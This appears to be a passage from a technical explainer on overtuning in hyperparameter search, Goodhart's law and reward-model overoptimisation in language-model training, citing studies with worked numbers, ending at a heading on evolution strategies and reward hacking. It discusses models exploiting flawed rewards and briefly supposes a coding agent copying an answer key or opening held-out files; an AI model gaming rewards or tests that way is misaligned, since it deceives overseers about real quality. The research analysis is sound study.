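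Meta-overfitting can occur without overtuning, because an error shared by every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Low overtuning also doesn't show that a search was good, since a search with only one trial can't overtune. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a single trial ends with a true error of 0.35, while a ten-trial search overtunes by 0.02 but reaches 0.22.

### How often searches overtune

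Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning results: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1, and the data from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). Each collection has a validation and a test result for every configuration. The results came from random searches or from grids that the researchers could use to simulate a random search.

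Relative overtuning divides by the improvement the search achieved, so it is unstable when the improvement is tiny and undefined when it is zero. The researchers therefore excluded the runs that improved test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 38.5 per cent of the total. Of the remaining runs, about 60 per cent had no overtuning, 70 per cent had relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10 per cent had severe overtuning, which is about 6 per cent of all runs.

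The true share of bad outcomes could be higher than the headline percentages. If the first configuration was the best of all the incumbents and the search replaced it with something worse, the improvement is zero and the percentages exclude the run, even though this is the most obvious way for a search to do harm.

Noise in the test results, by contrast, inflates measured overtuning. Overtuning is measured by comparing the final incumbent with whichever earlier one did best on the test set, and that earlier one may have been lucky. Two equally good incumbents will usually get slightly different test results, so some of the measured overtuning is due to chance.

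The amount of overtuning also varied widely between collections. FCNet had almost none, and LCBench and PD1 had very little. In TabRepo and the Nagler data, more than half of the runs overtuned, and more than 15 per cent did so severely. The Nagler data include searches with only 500 examples, where a single split leaves 100 for validation. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error on 100 examples is four percentage points.

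To separate the causes, Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to 14,400 random searches from the Nagler data, each with 500 trials. These searches covered ten classification datasets, four learning algorithms, three dataset sizes, three metrics and four ways of splitting the data. They modelled the Bayesian searches separately, over 250 trials. The table shows the main coefficients as multipliers, so 0.5 means half the odds or half the size.

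| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, when present |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | 2.1 | 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.2 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one split | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.62 | 0.61 |
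| CatBoost instead of a linear model | 5.0 | 15 |
| HEBO instead of random search | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| SMAC3 instead of random search | 1.21 | 0.77 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and log loss penalises confident wrong predictions. Searches that optimised accuracy overtuned least often but lost the most when they did. The learning algorithm mattered most. CatBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees, is far more flexible than the linear model.

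The Bayesian optimisation programs HEBO and SMAC3 overtuned slightly more often than random search, but less severely. HEBO also had lower test regret. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a surrogate model may smooth out some of the noise.

The odds of overtuning roughly doubled over the first 380 trials and then levelled off. A random search rarely finds a new incumbent late in the search, because trial t has only a 1 in t chance of beating all the earlier ones. On average, it finds about six incumbents in the first 250 trials and fewer than one more in the next 250, so there are few late chances to replace a good configuration with a worse one by mistake.

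The models leave out interactions between factors, so each multiplier is an average that may not hold in a particular case. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

Overfitting was less of a concern in other experiments. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test regret fell together over searches of up to 200 trials, and no method overfitted enough to need early stopping.

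Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of tuning on the test set (*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, 2026). In each run they trained 30 random configurations, then picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, tuning on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the network. Variation between runs was larger, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.29 points. On MRPC, a paraphrase task with about 4,000 examples in total, the increase was 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as large as the variation between runs.

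The increase was small partly because both rules often picked the same configuration. They did so in nearly half of the runs on CIFAR-10 but in only about one in eight on MRPC. This fits Russo and Zou's bound, since selecting a configuration that would win on any dataset reveals little about the noise. The ranking of the eight networks stayed the same on CIFAR-10, and two adjacent networks swapped places on MRPC.

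Fregonara and colleagues tested only random search, mostly with 30 trials, and they note that an adaptive search could exploit the test set more. The mathematics company has 400 validation questions and several closely matched configurations, so its situation is more like MRPC than CIFAR-10. None of these studies measured overtuning on language models scored by a reward model.

### Cross-validation and reshuffled splits

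Cross-validation reduces the noise in each score. In five-fold cross-validation, developers divide the data into five parts, train five times with a different part left out each time, and average the scores on the left-out parts. Nagler and colleagues calculate that this has a fifth of the noise variance of a single split that holds out 20 per cent of the data for validation.

Five-fold cross-validation takes five training runs per configuration, and repeating it with five different divisions takes 25. Most of the benefit comes from the first five runs. In Schneider and colleagues' models, five-fold cross-validation lowered final test regret by about 0.006 compared with a single split, and the repeated version lowered it by about 0.007. With a fixed budget, the repeated version can test only a fifth as many configurations.

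For language models, even five runs may take too much compute. Adding validation questions usually takes less, because it requires no new training, but it doesn't average out the variation between training seeds. Developers can also save runs by stopping the evaluation of a configuration once its first few results are poor.

Reshuffling means drawing a new random split of the data for each configuration, which adds almost no computation. Each score is as noisy as it would be on a fixed split, but the noise is now mostly different for each configuration. On a single fixed split, an unlucky set of validation examples can give a whole region of good configurations poor scores. If each configuration has its own split, at least one good configuration will probably get a score that reflects its quality.

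Nagler and colleagues prove a bound on the expected regret of the chosen configuration:

σ × √d × [8 + B(τ) − A(τ)]

Here σ is the noise, d is the number of settings, and τ² measures how much of the correlation between configurations' noise remains. It is 1 for a fixed split and 0.2 for a reshuffled split with 20 per cent of the data used for validation. B reflects the chance that a bad configuration wins by luck, and A the chance that a good one benefits from luck. Reshuffling increases both, so it can help or hurt. The constants are too large for numerical predictions, but the researchers' simulations match the pattern. Reshuffling helped when many configurations were nearly as good as the best and their noise was only weakly correlated, and it hurt when the noise was strongly correlated.

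When noise is strongly correlated across configurations, most of the error on a fixed split is shared and doesn't affect the ranking. Reshuffling the split for each configuration turns that shared error into differences between their scores. Suppose two of the company's assistants each have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and exactly one of them is right on 10 per cent of questions. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.6 points if both answer the same 400 questions, and 2.8 points if each answers a separate set of 400. The company would therefore do better to keep its questions fixed, at least when comparing similar assistants.

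In experiments on ten small and medium-sized classification datasets, reshuffling a single split often matched the final test performance of ordinary five-fold cross-validation with a fifth of the training runs. Random search, HEBO and SMAC3 all benefited, and the gap between random search and the other two narrowed. Reshuffling made almost no difference to cross-validation, as the theory predicts, because cross-validation already uses every example for validation once. For log loss with small samples, it usually made the result worse.

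Schneider and colleagues also found that reshuffling had mixed effects. Averaged over all settings, it raised both the odds and the size of overtuning by about 5 per cent. For a single split scored by ROC AUC, it cut both by about a quarter and lowered test regret by 0.006, but increased meta-overfitting by 0.055. In that setting, the chosen configurations were better, but their reported scores were more exaggerated.

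### Stopping early

If long searches overtune more, stopping sooner might help. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, derive a stopping rule from a simple inequality. Suppose no configuration's validation loss differs from its true loss by more than e, and the incumbent's validation loss is within r of the lowest possible. Then

incumbent's true loss − lowest true loss ≤ 2e + r

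Further search can reduce r but not e. Once r is smaller than e, most of the possible error comes from the validation data, so there is little point in continuing.

Neither quantity is known, so the program estimates both. It fits a Gaussian process to the results, then uses it to compute a pessimistic estimate of the best loss found so far and an optimistic estimate of the best loss anywhere. The gap between these estimates is an upper bound on r, as long as the Gaussian process is reliable. The program stops when the gap falls below the standard deviation of the incumbent's cross-validation estimate. For ten-fold cross-validation, the variance of that estimate is about 0.21 times the variance between the folds.

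Makarova and colleagues tested the rule on 19 small datasets, with a budget of 200 trials:

| Stopping rule | Time saved, random forest | Time saved, XGBoost | Increase in test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their rule | 32% | 14% | 0.3–0.4% |
| No improvement for 50 trials | 50% | 50% | 1.5–2.1% |
| No improvement for 10 trials | 84% | 84% | 3.1–5.1% |

All three rules made the average test error slightly worse. Stopping early avoided overtuning in some runs, but on average the searches were still making real progress when they were stopped, as in the normal model. The results therefore support early stopping more as a way to save computation than as a way to find better configurations.

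Schneider and colleagues reached a similar result when they added the rule to HEBO. It cut the odds of overtuning by about 40 per cent, but made the final configuration worse nearly as often as it made it better. Part of the reduction follows from the definition of overtuning, because a shorter search has fewer earlier incumbents that could outperform the final one.

The rule stops too soon if the Gaussian process underestimates how much improvement remains. In tests on neural networks without cross-validation, Makarova and colleagues let the user set the tolerance for regret directly. At a tolerance of 0.01, the rule stopped all 200 searches, and the true regret exceeded the tolerance in 41 of them. The rule's threshold is also uncertain, because the variance of a cross-validation score has no unbiased estimate.

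Many programs can resume a search after it stops. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) says that for local methods such as evolution strategies, stopping and restarting can use a budget better than one long run. But a developer who restarts several times and keeps the best result is again selecting among noisy scores.

### Choosing the final configuration more carefully

The developers can also keep the search as it is and change how they pick from its results. For example, they can rescore a few finalists on a separate selection set that the search has never used. In the normal model with 100 configurations, suppose they rescore the top ten this way, with the same amount of noise, and pick the one with the best average of its two scores. The winner's expected true value rises from 1.77 to about 2.0. Rescoring all 100 would raise it to only 2.05 and require ten times as many new evaluations.

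The winner's average is still too high, because it is the highest of ten. Reporting an unbiased result takes a third set of questions.

A selection set can make results worse when data are scarce. Lévesque tested one in 2018 while tuning support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on 118 datasets. According to Schneider and colleagues, the final classifiers did worse because the set took examples away from training and tuning. The company would lose less, since its inner loop doesn't need the answer key's questions for training, but someone still has to write the new questions.

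A Bayesian search lets the developers choose without extra data, by picking the configuration with the best posterior mean (the surrogate's final prediction) instead of the best observed score. Suppose configuration A scores 0.74 but similar configurations average 0.68, while B scores 0.73 and its neighbours average 0.72. A's lead is probably luck, and the surrogate may well rank B first.

This helps only if the surrogate has information beyond the score. In the normal model, the posterior mean is half the score for every configuration, so the ranking doesn't change, but it does when noise levels differ. In the earlier example with unstable configurations, an adjustment that uses the noise levels would multiply an unstable configuration's score of 6.5 by 1/(1 + 9), giving 0.65, and leave the best stable one at 3.2. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment for decisions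 in general. The developers first need to measure the noise, for instance by training some configurations with several seeds.

Lévesque found that selecting by posterior mean improved results further when combined with reshuffling. This takes little computation, but a poor surrogate can make the choice worse. If the surrogate varies more smoothly than the true scores, it will underestimate a narrow region of excellent configurations by treating their high scores as noise.

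### Reusing held-out data

In Russo and Zou's bound, the mutual information is zero the first time developers use a held-out set, but not once they react to the result and test on the same set again.

Combining sets of answers based on their scores can inflate the result much more than picking the highest-scoring set. If 100 sets of random answers are scored on 400 yes-or-no questions, the best set will get about 56 per cent right by luck. Someone who learns all 100 scores can do better by reversing the answers in every set that scored below half and then taking a majority vote on each question. The vote gets about 66 per cent right, but would get 50 per cent on new questions.

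Ordinary developers don't behave like this, and the evidence of damage from reuse is limited. Schneider and colleagues cite a large study of Kaggle competitions that found little sign of substantial overfitting, even though contestants submit models repeatedly to a public leaderboard. Fregonara and colleagues describe similar results for new versions of well-known image test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on a new CIFAR-10 set, mainly because the new images were different, and the ranking of models held. Models trained on the same data also make similar predictions, which means that many submissions provide less information about the test set than you would expect from their number.

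Where reuse is a concern, a program can limit what each test reveals. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews the theory of how limiting the information from earlier tests limits the bias of later ones. The best-known method is the reusable holdout, or Thresholdout, proposed by Dwork and colleagues in 2015. For each model, the program compares the score on the developers' own data with the score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the score on the developers' data, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and it can give only a fixed number of such answers. The Ladder, designed for leaderboards, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a significant margin.

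These methods lose precision, which matters most for small sets. With 400 questions, a threshold of two standard errors is four percentage points, so the developers would not detect a real improvement of two points. A search that used Ladder scores directly would also produce long runs of tied scores, which a rank-based evolution strategy would have to order arbitrarily. The guarantees also assume that the data can be accessed only through the mechanism, which may be false for a coding agent that can open files.

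Some of the theory also requires independent data points. Thresholdout's noise is based on differential privacy, and *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) shows that one guarantee for the more permissive form of differential privacy holds only when the data points are independent. A question set with several versions of the same problem would not meet this requirement.

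A company with enough questions can avoid more complicated methods by using each held-out set only once. For example, it can divide 2,000 spare questions into five sets of 400. This allows five unbiased checks, each with a standard error of about two points, before the company has to write more questions.

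## When a higher reward-model score means a worse result

In the normal model of the previous section, noise exaggerates the winner's score, but a higher score still means a better configuration on average. If the proxy is misspecified, raising its score further can lower the true objective. Whether this happens depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors, whether those errors favour bad candidates, and which constraints limit the search.

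### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise:

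- **Regressional:** the proxy is the goal plus something else, and selecting for the proxy selects for both. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extremes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a reward model that has only seen cases where longer answers were better, and so keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.
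- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** someone with other aims manipulates the proxy, as a coding agent might by copying the answer key.

Regressional Goodhart can't make the true objective fall if the true values and the errors are independent and normal, as in the previous section's model. Gao and colleagues measured real falls, so another mechanism must have been involved, and they mainly suspect extremal Goodhart.

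### Rare, very large errors

Suppose a candidate's score is s = u + e, where u is its true value and e is a systematic error that varies between candidates. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of selecting high scores depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

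For example, suppose the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors are usually below 0.1 but follow a power law, so that errors above a given size are 5.7 times as common as errors above twice that size.

| Candidates selected | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Score of at least 1.1 | 0.88 |
| Score of at least 1.5 | 0.71 |
| Score of at least 2 | 0.64 |
| Score of at least 10 | 0.52 |

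Mild selection helps a lot, but extreme selection is barely better than choosing at random. A perfect candidate needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a worthless one needs an error of 10. With this error distribution, an error above 9 is only 1.3 times as likely as an error above 10, so a score of 10 is hardly any evidence of quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several combinations, with errors independent of the true values:

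| True values | Errors | True value as the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |

In the third case, strict selection can be counterproductive even when the overall correlation between score and true value is high. With a correlation of 0.99, this can happen when selecting less than about the top 14 per cent. A search that keeps the best of a hundred configurations selects the top 1 per cent, which would require a correlation of about 0.99995 to be safe.

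### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers hope that a KL penalty keeps the trained model in the range where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

Their proof builds a model that behaves like the reference model except that, with a small probability c/t, it gives an answer whose reward is above t. This raises the average reward by about c or more, however large t is. Suppose c is 10 and the reference model produces a reward above t with probability 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the new model's KL divergence is about 0.15 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With t = 1,000,000, it is only 0.0003 nats. The average reward still rises by about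 10 or more in this second case, but the model's answers are unchanged 99.999 per cent of the time, so its true value need not improve.

This trick requires much more KL divergence when the tail is light. If the reference model produces a reward above t with probability e^−t, the same gain at t = 1,000 requires about 9.9 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper bound.

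Researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for extreme answers found no easy way to exploit the scores. Giving the best answer it found 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the reward by less than 0.03. This evidence is indirect because the researchers observed the rewards, not the errors, and a stronger search might find worse cases. The mathematics company's score can't have a heavy tail because it always lies between 0 and 1.

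### Errors that favour bad candidates

If a reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimising harder would keep improving the result. Kwa and colleagues think the declines that Gao and colleagues measured occurred because the errors were not independent of the true value.

In their example, true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the other scores have no error. The error averages zero at every true value, and its tail is light. Yet the average true value is about 0.74 among candidates that score above 1 and only 0.32 among those that score above 4. Most of the very high scores come from mediocre candidates, because only their scores can be raised by error.

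Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analysed dependence more generally. If u and e are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, then the expected true value among candidates scoring above a high threshold is approximately

threshold × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that a is larger than b, which makes the multiplier positive, so the true value keeps rising. The multiplier can be negative if the errors vary more than the true values and are strongly negatively correlated with them. For example, it is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The true value then falls from the start, so a jointly normal model can't produce a rise followed by a fall.

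Majka and El-Mhamdi also studied a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mainly among candidates with low true values. In this case, selecting for high scores drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Tail thickness alone is therefore not enough to predict the harm.

### Running into a constraint

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation that involves no random errors. It describes each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and moving a policy in that direction raises its expected reward fastest.

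If the directions of the proxy and the true objective are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction also improves the true objective at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and has to move along it, which can still raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

In two dimensions, let the proxy's direction be (1, 0) and the true objective's be (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. Each unit of movement in the interior raises the proxy reward by 1 and the true reward by 0.6. Suppose the policy then hits a face and slides along it in the direction (0.6, −0.8). Each unit of this movement raises the proxy reward by 0.6 but lowers the true reward by 0.28. The company could see something similar if it trains an assistant to write more confident summaries. The summaries displace nothing while answers are under the 1,000-token limit, but once answers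 reach it, they displace the worked steps that students need.

The proxy reward gained per unit of movement never increases along the path of steepest ascent. Karwowski and colleagues use this in a stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is at most θ, training should stop when the gain per unit falls below sin θ times the gain in the proxy's own direction. In the example, sin θ is 0.8, so training continues along the first stretch, where the gain is 1, and stops at the face, where the gain drops to 0.6.

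They tested the idea in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, using proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results. Their stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to stop as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy might fall, even if the actual one would still have risen. It also needs a reliable value for θ, because the guarantee no longer holds if that value is too small.

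### Ending below the starting point

With independent heavy-tailed errors, the selected candidate's true value falls back to that of an unselected one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study when a capable agent does much worse than that if its reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it.

Their argument compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and does little harm. A very capable robot that maximises a random reward function may rearrange the world into something useless to people. If most outcomes that such an agent could bring about are nearly worthless, a proxy reward has to carry a lot of information about the true objective to be safe. Marklund and colleagues prove that the required information is at least

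(1/p) × [v log(v/q) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here v is the lowest acceptable value, and q is slightly above the average value from optimising an arbitrary reward. The highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome is p. With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A preference judgement between two answers provides at most one bit, so the developers would need at least about 2.3 million judgements.

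The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, so they may need far less data. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value and argue that the bound stays large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

A theorem called Goldilocks' law states that, however little information the developers can provide, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will beat no optimisation. This supports stopping at an intermediate point, but developers need measurements to find that point.

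### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first detailed measurements for language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a stronger "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to stand in for the true objective. It labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

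They measured the amount of optimisation by d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score's gain R followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of β times that distance.

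With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 0.5 when d = 1, or about six samples, and falls to zero at d = 2, or about 147 samples. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when d ≈ 2.72 and falls to zero at d ≈ 7.39. These figures don't show which method is better, because in practice each has its own coefficients.

Overshooting the peak loses more of the gain than stopping short by the same factor, whatever the coefficients. In reinforcement learning, stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85 per cent of the maximum gain, and going to double the distance keeps 61 per cent. In best-of-n, half the distance keeps 75 per cent and double keeps none.

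Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxy models and more preference data both improved the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Optimisation improved the gold score less for a language model with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a KL budget for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

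Gold scores for individual answers change less smoothly than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the correct answer's. A gold reward model only approximates human judgement, and the experiments don't measure the error in that approximation.

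Gao and colleagues interpreted α as reflecting regressional Goodhart and β as mostly reflecting extremal Goodhart. They didn't expect their language models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

The formula also suggests why developers should collect new preference data during training. If they retrain the reward model in k equally spaced rounds, the coefficients stay the same each time, and the distances add up, then the gain increases by βd log k and the peak moves k times further out. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which comes from the fitted curve.

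### The same pattern without a reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), do not use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tested each method at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat human-written ones.

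Win rates generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, models did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a peak but don't establish the curve's exact shape.

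The training statistics showed little sign of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the accuracy at predicting preferences had little relation to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy was related to the win rate only because larger models did better on both. An outer loop that used these statistics as its score would have had almost no information about where the win rate peaked.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

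More preference data should make a reward model more accurate, and a more accurate reward model should allow more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one from a simplified model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

In their model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. The developers have M comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget of K nats. Any method that uses only these comparisons then has an expected gain of at most

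σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives two separate limits, and the smaller one applies:

1. **Divergence.** A policy that ignores the rewards gets the average reward. If another policy diverges from it by at most K, a standard inequality for normal rewards limits its gain to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K).
2. **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Of the 2M responses, about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the expected gain from even the best of them is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

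Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this bound. They compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) responses, which gives a nearly complete ranking of the group. The same form of law holds if the judgements are noisy.

Since d = √K, the divergence limit is the straight line 1.41σd, which has the same form as the αd term in Gao and colleagues' formulas. The data limit puts a ceiling on the bound. If p is 0.01 and the company has 10,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 5.3, so divergence beyond 5.3 nats can't raise the bound. With 100,000 comparisons, the figure is 7.6 nats, so ten times the data raises the maximum gain by only 20 per cent. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons before it reaches the data limit.

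Because the bound levels off rather than falling, it shows where more divergence stops being useful but not where it starts to do harm. Harm arises when a proxy confidently overrates responses that its training data don't cover. A cautious proxy would give those responses an average score.

To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score across all strengths of optimisation, then fitted the curve a + b√log M to these peaks.

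The curve explained 97.0 to 99.2 per cent of the variance with noiseless labels and 94.7 to 96.3 per cent with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. But for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range of the experiment.

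Other features of the experiment limit what it shows about KL budgets. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. Some of the benefit of larger datasets may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The researchers also located each peak using the gold scores, which real developers don't have. They fitted the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurred. They trained no language models against the proxies and used no human judgements.

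Developers can still use the law to adjust a budget they have already checked. It can't supply a budget from scratch, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. But when pM is large, the difference between the budgets for two dataset sizes doesn't depend on p. If human evaluation has shown that 5 nats works well with 10,000 comparisons, doubling the data justifies trying about 5.7 nats (an increase of log 2), not 10.

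### Tuning the KL penalty by proxy reward

The strength of the KL penalty, the learning rate and the training length all affect how far the model moves from its starting point. An outer loop that searches over these settings and scores them by proxy reward will favour the ones that move the model furthest, because the proxy reward usually keeps rising after the gold score has peaked.

Suppose the gold score follows the reinforcement-learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5, and the proxy reward equals d. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d. With a penalty of strength λ, the inner loop maximises d − λd² and settles at d = 1/(2λ).

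| Penalty strength λ | Distance d | Proxy reward | Proxy reward minus penalty | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.23 |
| 0.0625 | 8 | 8 | 4 | −0.32 |

The search picks the weakest penalty, which produces a model worse than the starting model. Subtracting the penalty from each run's score doesn't help, because each run uses its own penalty weight λ, and the penalised reward also rises as λ falls. This is the same problem as letting an optimiser choose the strength of its own regularisation. A wider search range or a larger budget makes the outcome worse, because the search can then find an even weaker penalty.

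Training length has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the number of steps. A search that can extend training will keep doing so while the proxy reward rises. A higher learning rate may also move the model further in the same number of steps, unless it is high enough to make training unstable.

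Gao and colleagues compared several penalty strengths, though they didn't run an outer loop. In their experiments, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the model had reached, so a stronger penalty was equivalent to stopping earlier. At the same divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in gold score. Comparing configurations by proxy reward at a fixed divergence could therefore still favour one whose gold score is no better. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

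The outer loop therefore needs a score from outside the inner loop's reward model, even if the developers also use ensembles or constraints to make the reward more robust. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may share its errors, so some of the judgements should come from people. The company could save models at several divergences and ask teachers to compare each with the starting model on 400 questions. Each win rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. That is too imprecise to locate the peak exactly, but the curve is fairly flat there. Between d = 2 and d = 4 in the example, the gold score stays within 10 per cent of its maximum. If two divergences look equally good, the smaller one is safer, because overshooting does more harm than stopping short.

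## Whether evolution strategies exploit a reward less than reinforcement learning

If some training methods exploit a faulty reward less than others, developers could reduce reward hacking by switching methods without changing the reward. Qiu and colleagues, who used their z-score evolution strategy (ES) for training in the inner loop, claim that ES is "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking than reinforcement learning.

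### The conciseness experiment

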